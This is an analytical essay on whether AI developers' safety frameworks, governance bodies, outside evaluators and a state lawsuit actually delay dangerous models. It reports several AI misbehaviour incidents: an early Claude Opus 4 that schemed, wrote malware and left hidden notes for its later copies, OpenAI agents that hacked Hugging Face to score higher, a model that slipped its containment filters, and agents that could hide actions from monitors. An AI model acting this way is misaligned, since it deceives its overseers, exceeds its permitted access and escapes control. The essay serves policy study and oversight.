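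OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, can accept or reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide, and the board approves changes to the policy. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its own governance bodies.

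A company can therefore change every part of its framework. If a model exceeds a test's limit, the company could raise the limit, which would be much faster than improving its safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been realistic, since trusted employees are hard to stop, but it did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

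California's SB 53 lets the state punish a developer that breaks its published framework, which should make promises harder to drop, but companies can write a separate framework for the law. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, covers models OpenAI has released but only some of those it uses internally. A company might break its stricter voluntary policy without breaking the one it wrote for regulators, and it is unclear how much of the voluntary policy a court would enforce.

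### Exceptions for competition

All three companies have left themselves room to relax if their competitors are less careful:

| | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and not add meaningfully to the overall risk |
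| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Make its use of the framework depend on whether others adopt similar rules | None specified |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Continue developing when it lacks the safeguards it would want | It would delay if it considered itself the leader and the risk of catastrophe significant |

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. A 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without them. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

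Kaplan's argument is sometimes right. If a competitor's unprotected model already gives terrorists all the help they can use, another company that withholds a similar model protects almost nobody. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and all of them may then release models that none would have released alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

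A company may not know whether the exception applies. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors have comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company has proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published. Amodei would let a government agency set the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Those thresholds would bind every developer.

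### Five models and training runs that developers held back

| | Who set the measure | Who judged it | What changed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | Apollo advised, Anthropic decided | More training before release | Not public |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access for selected organisations only | Part of a lead of several months |
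| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | A two-week pause in some training, with the largest run on hold | Delays and extra computing |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | An 11-day pause for the most capable models | The delay and one abandoned run |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Next model's training moved to January | At least six weeks, and staff moved to safety work |

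#### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working with OpenAI, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aims. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally.

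Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and explained that the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, partly because staff had accidentally left out some training data. Anthropic trained the model further, judged that it had largely fixed the problem, and released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Apollo had no power to stop the release, and Anthropic's own tests had found similar problems. Anthropic might have fixed the model without Apollo's advice, and may never have meant to sell the early version. The case shows that a developer can receive blunt advice and publish it, but it is weak evidence that outside testers can delay a model the developer wants to release.

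#### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before hackers had similar tools. The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was unclear how much of a practical advantage the model had in finding them.

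Anthropic said its framework had not required the restriction. Its executives responded to a danger that their written thresholds didn't cover, which is reassuring about their judgment but not about the thresholds. Amodei later wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards.

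#### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also found on August 7 that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

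OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended monitoring to training and tests that its earlier system had missed. This monitoring requires additional computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

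This is the best example of a written threshold affecting a training run, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. But OpenAI had already begun to stop work after the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold may have added little to what the company would have done anyway. The threshold also came too late to prevent the attack. The pause didn't end the project, since a version called GPT-6.2 Astra was public by November.

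According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Its confidence was at least partly misplaced, since Anthropic has admitted that its agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

#### OpenAI's September pause

The new safeguards soon failed. On September 20 an internal OpenAI model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and asked an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

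Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an August procedure under which staff must pause a training run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The run in this case continued for about five times that long. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch.

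OpenAI later introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. With the same alert and human response, it could have ended the September run in about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that research jobs in which models act as agents must now also be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration.

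OpenAI decided for itself when its fixes were good enough, and resumed training on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this by late October.

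#### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last beyond January if the work wasn't ready.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy them that day.

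The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research will continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Lifland's group expects that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The shorter wait has more effect because it applies to every new model.

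These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group favours a much longer pause. The forecasts also don't measure the main benefit Anthropic claims for its delay. If six weeks of security work stopped a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two days.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage of training. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. But it found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, filed on October 26. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false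 statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

Public embarrassment might influence companies even when nobody can compel them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has experts grade developers on their safety practices. The grades in the first three editions of its AI Safety Index were:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
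|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The higher grades don't show that the Index improved any company's conduct. Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, after receiving an F and before receiving a D. But at a summit in Seoul the previous May, Meta and other companies had already promised to publish frameworks by February. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, so some grades might have changed even if the companies had done nothing.

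An index of this kind probably influences what companies publish more than it influences decisions that would delay them by months, because a policy is quick to write and easy to grade. No company scored above a D in either 2025 edition for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI, and they continued to build more capable models. OpenAI received its C+ seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. No developer appears to have attributed a delayed release to its grade.

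### OpenAI's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has real power on paper. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring in October 2025, and agreed to several terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.
- It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
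- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can observe its meetings.

The second term matters most, because executives can't bypass the committee by raising a threshold. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it what a model can do, and most of its members also sat on the company's board when the terms took effect.

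There is no public record of the committee stopping a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request a delay to a release, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. OpenAI's account of the August pause doesn't mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the pause in private, or learned of it after executives had decided.

Employees can also limit a board's power in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to remove him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A committee that halted a valuable model might face similar pressure, although employees and investors would find a few months' delay much easier to accept than the loss of a chief executive.

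### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the Trust holds special shares that let it elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. Its appointees include the technology executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But no public record connects an appointment to a delayed model, and the Trust cannot halt a release itself. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or gradually replace them, while a release decision may take only weeks.

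Shareholders can also weaken the Trust. When Anthropic set up the Trust, the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. This provision guards against a badly run Trust, but shareholders could also use it to get around a strict one. If a delay threatened billions of dollars in revenue, the shareholders with the most to lose would be entitled to vote on the Trust's powers.

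### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

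These are allegations, and the lawsuit can't have caused the August and September pauses, though fear of legal action may have. The lawsuit is also unlikely to explain the agreements with four outside evaluators that OpenAI announced around the same time, since such negotiations usually take longer than a few days. OpenAI connected the agreements to its pledge at the White House.

The lawsuit may have its main effect later, if a settlement turns voluntary measures such as Control Room into legal duties. The state would then decide, with a judge's help, whether OpenAI had kept its promises. However, companies may publish fewer reports like OpenAI's on its own agents' misbehaviour if they expect the reports to be used as evidence against them.

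### What would settle the question

Developers could file the planned date, thresholds and tests with a regulator or an embedded evaluator before each large training run and release. They would later add the results, their safety staff's advice, the final decision and any changes made to the framework in the meantime. If Anthropic had filed its November date in September, others could check its claim that the date had moved.

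Cases in which safety staff and executives disagreed would be the most informative. A record with no objections would be harder to interpret, because engineers might have fixed every problem early or safety staff might have given up objecting.

Software is often late, so a delay for safety also has to be compared with the developer's usual delays. If its training runs usually start five weeks behind schedule for ordinary reasons, a six-week delay for safety may have added only one week.

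Even a small disclosure by boards would help. OpenAI's committee could publish each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it overruled the company's executives, without naming any model. If it won't, the attorneys general who negotiated its powers could ask for the figures.
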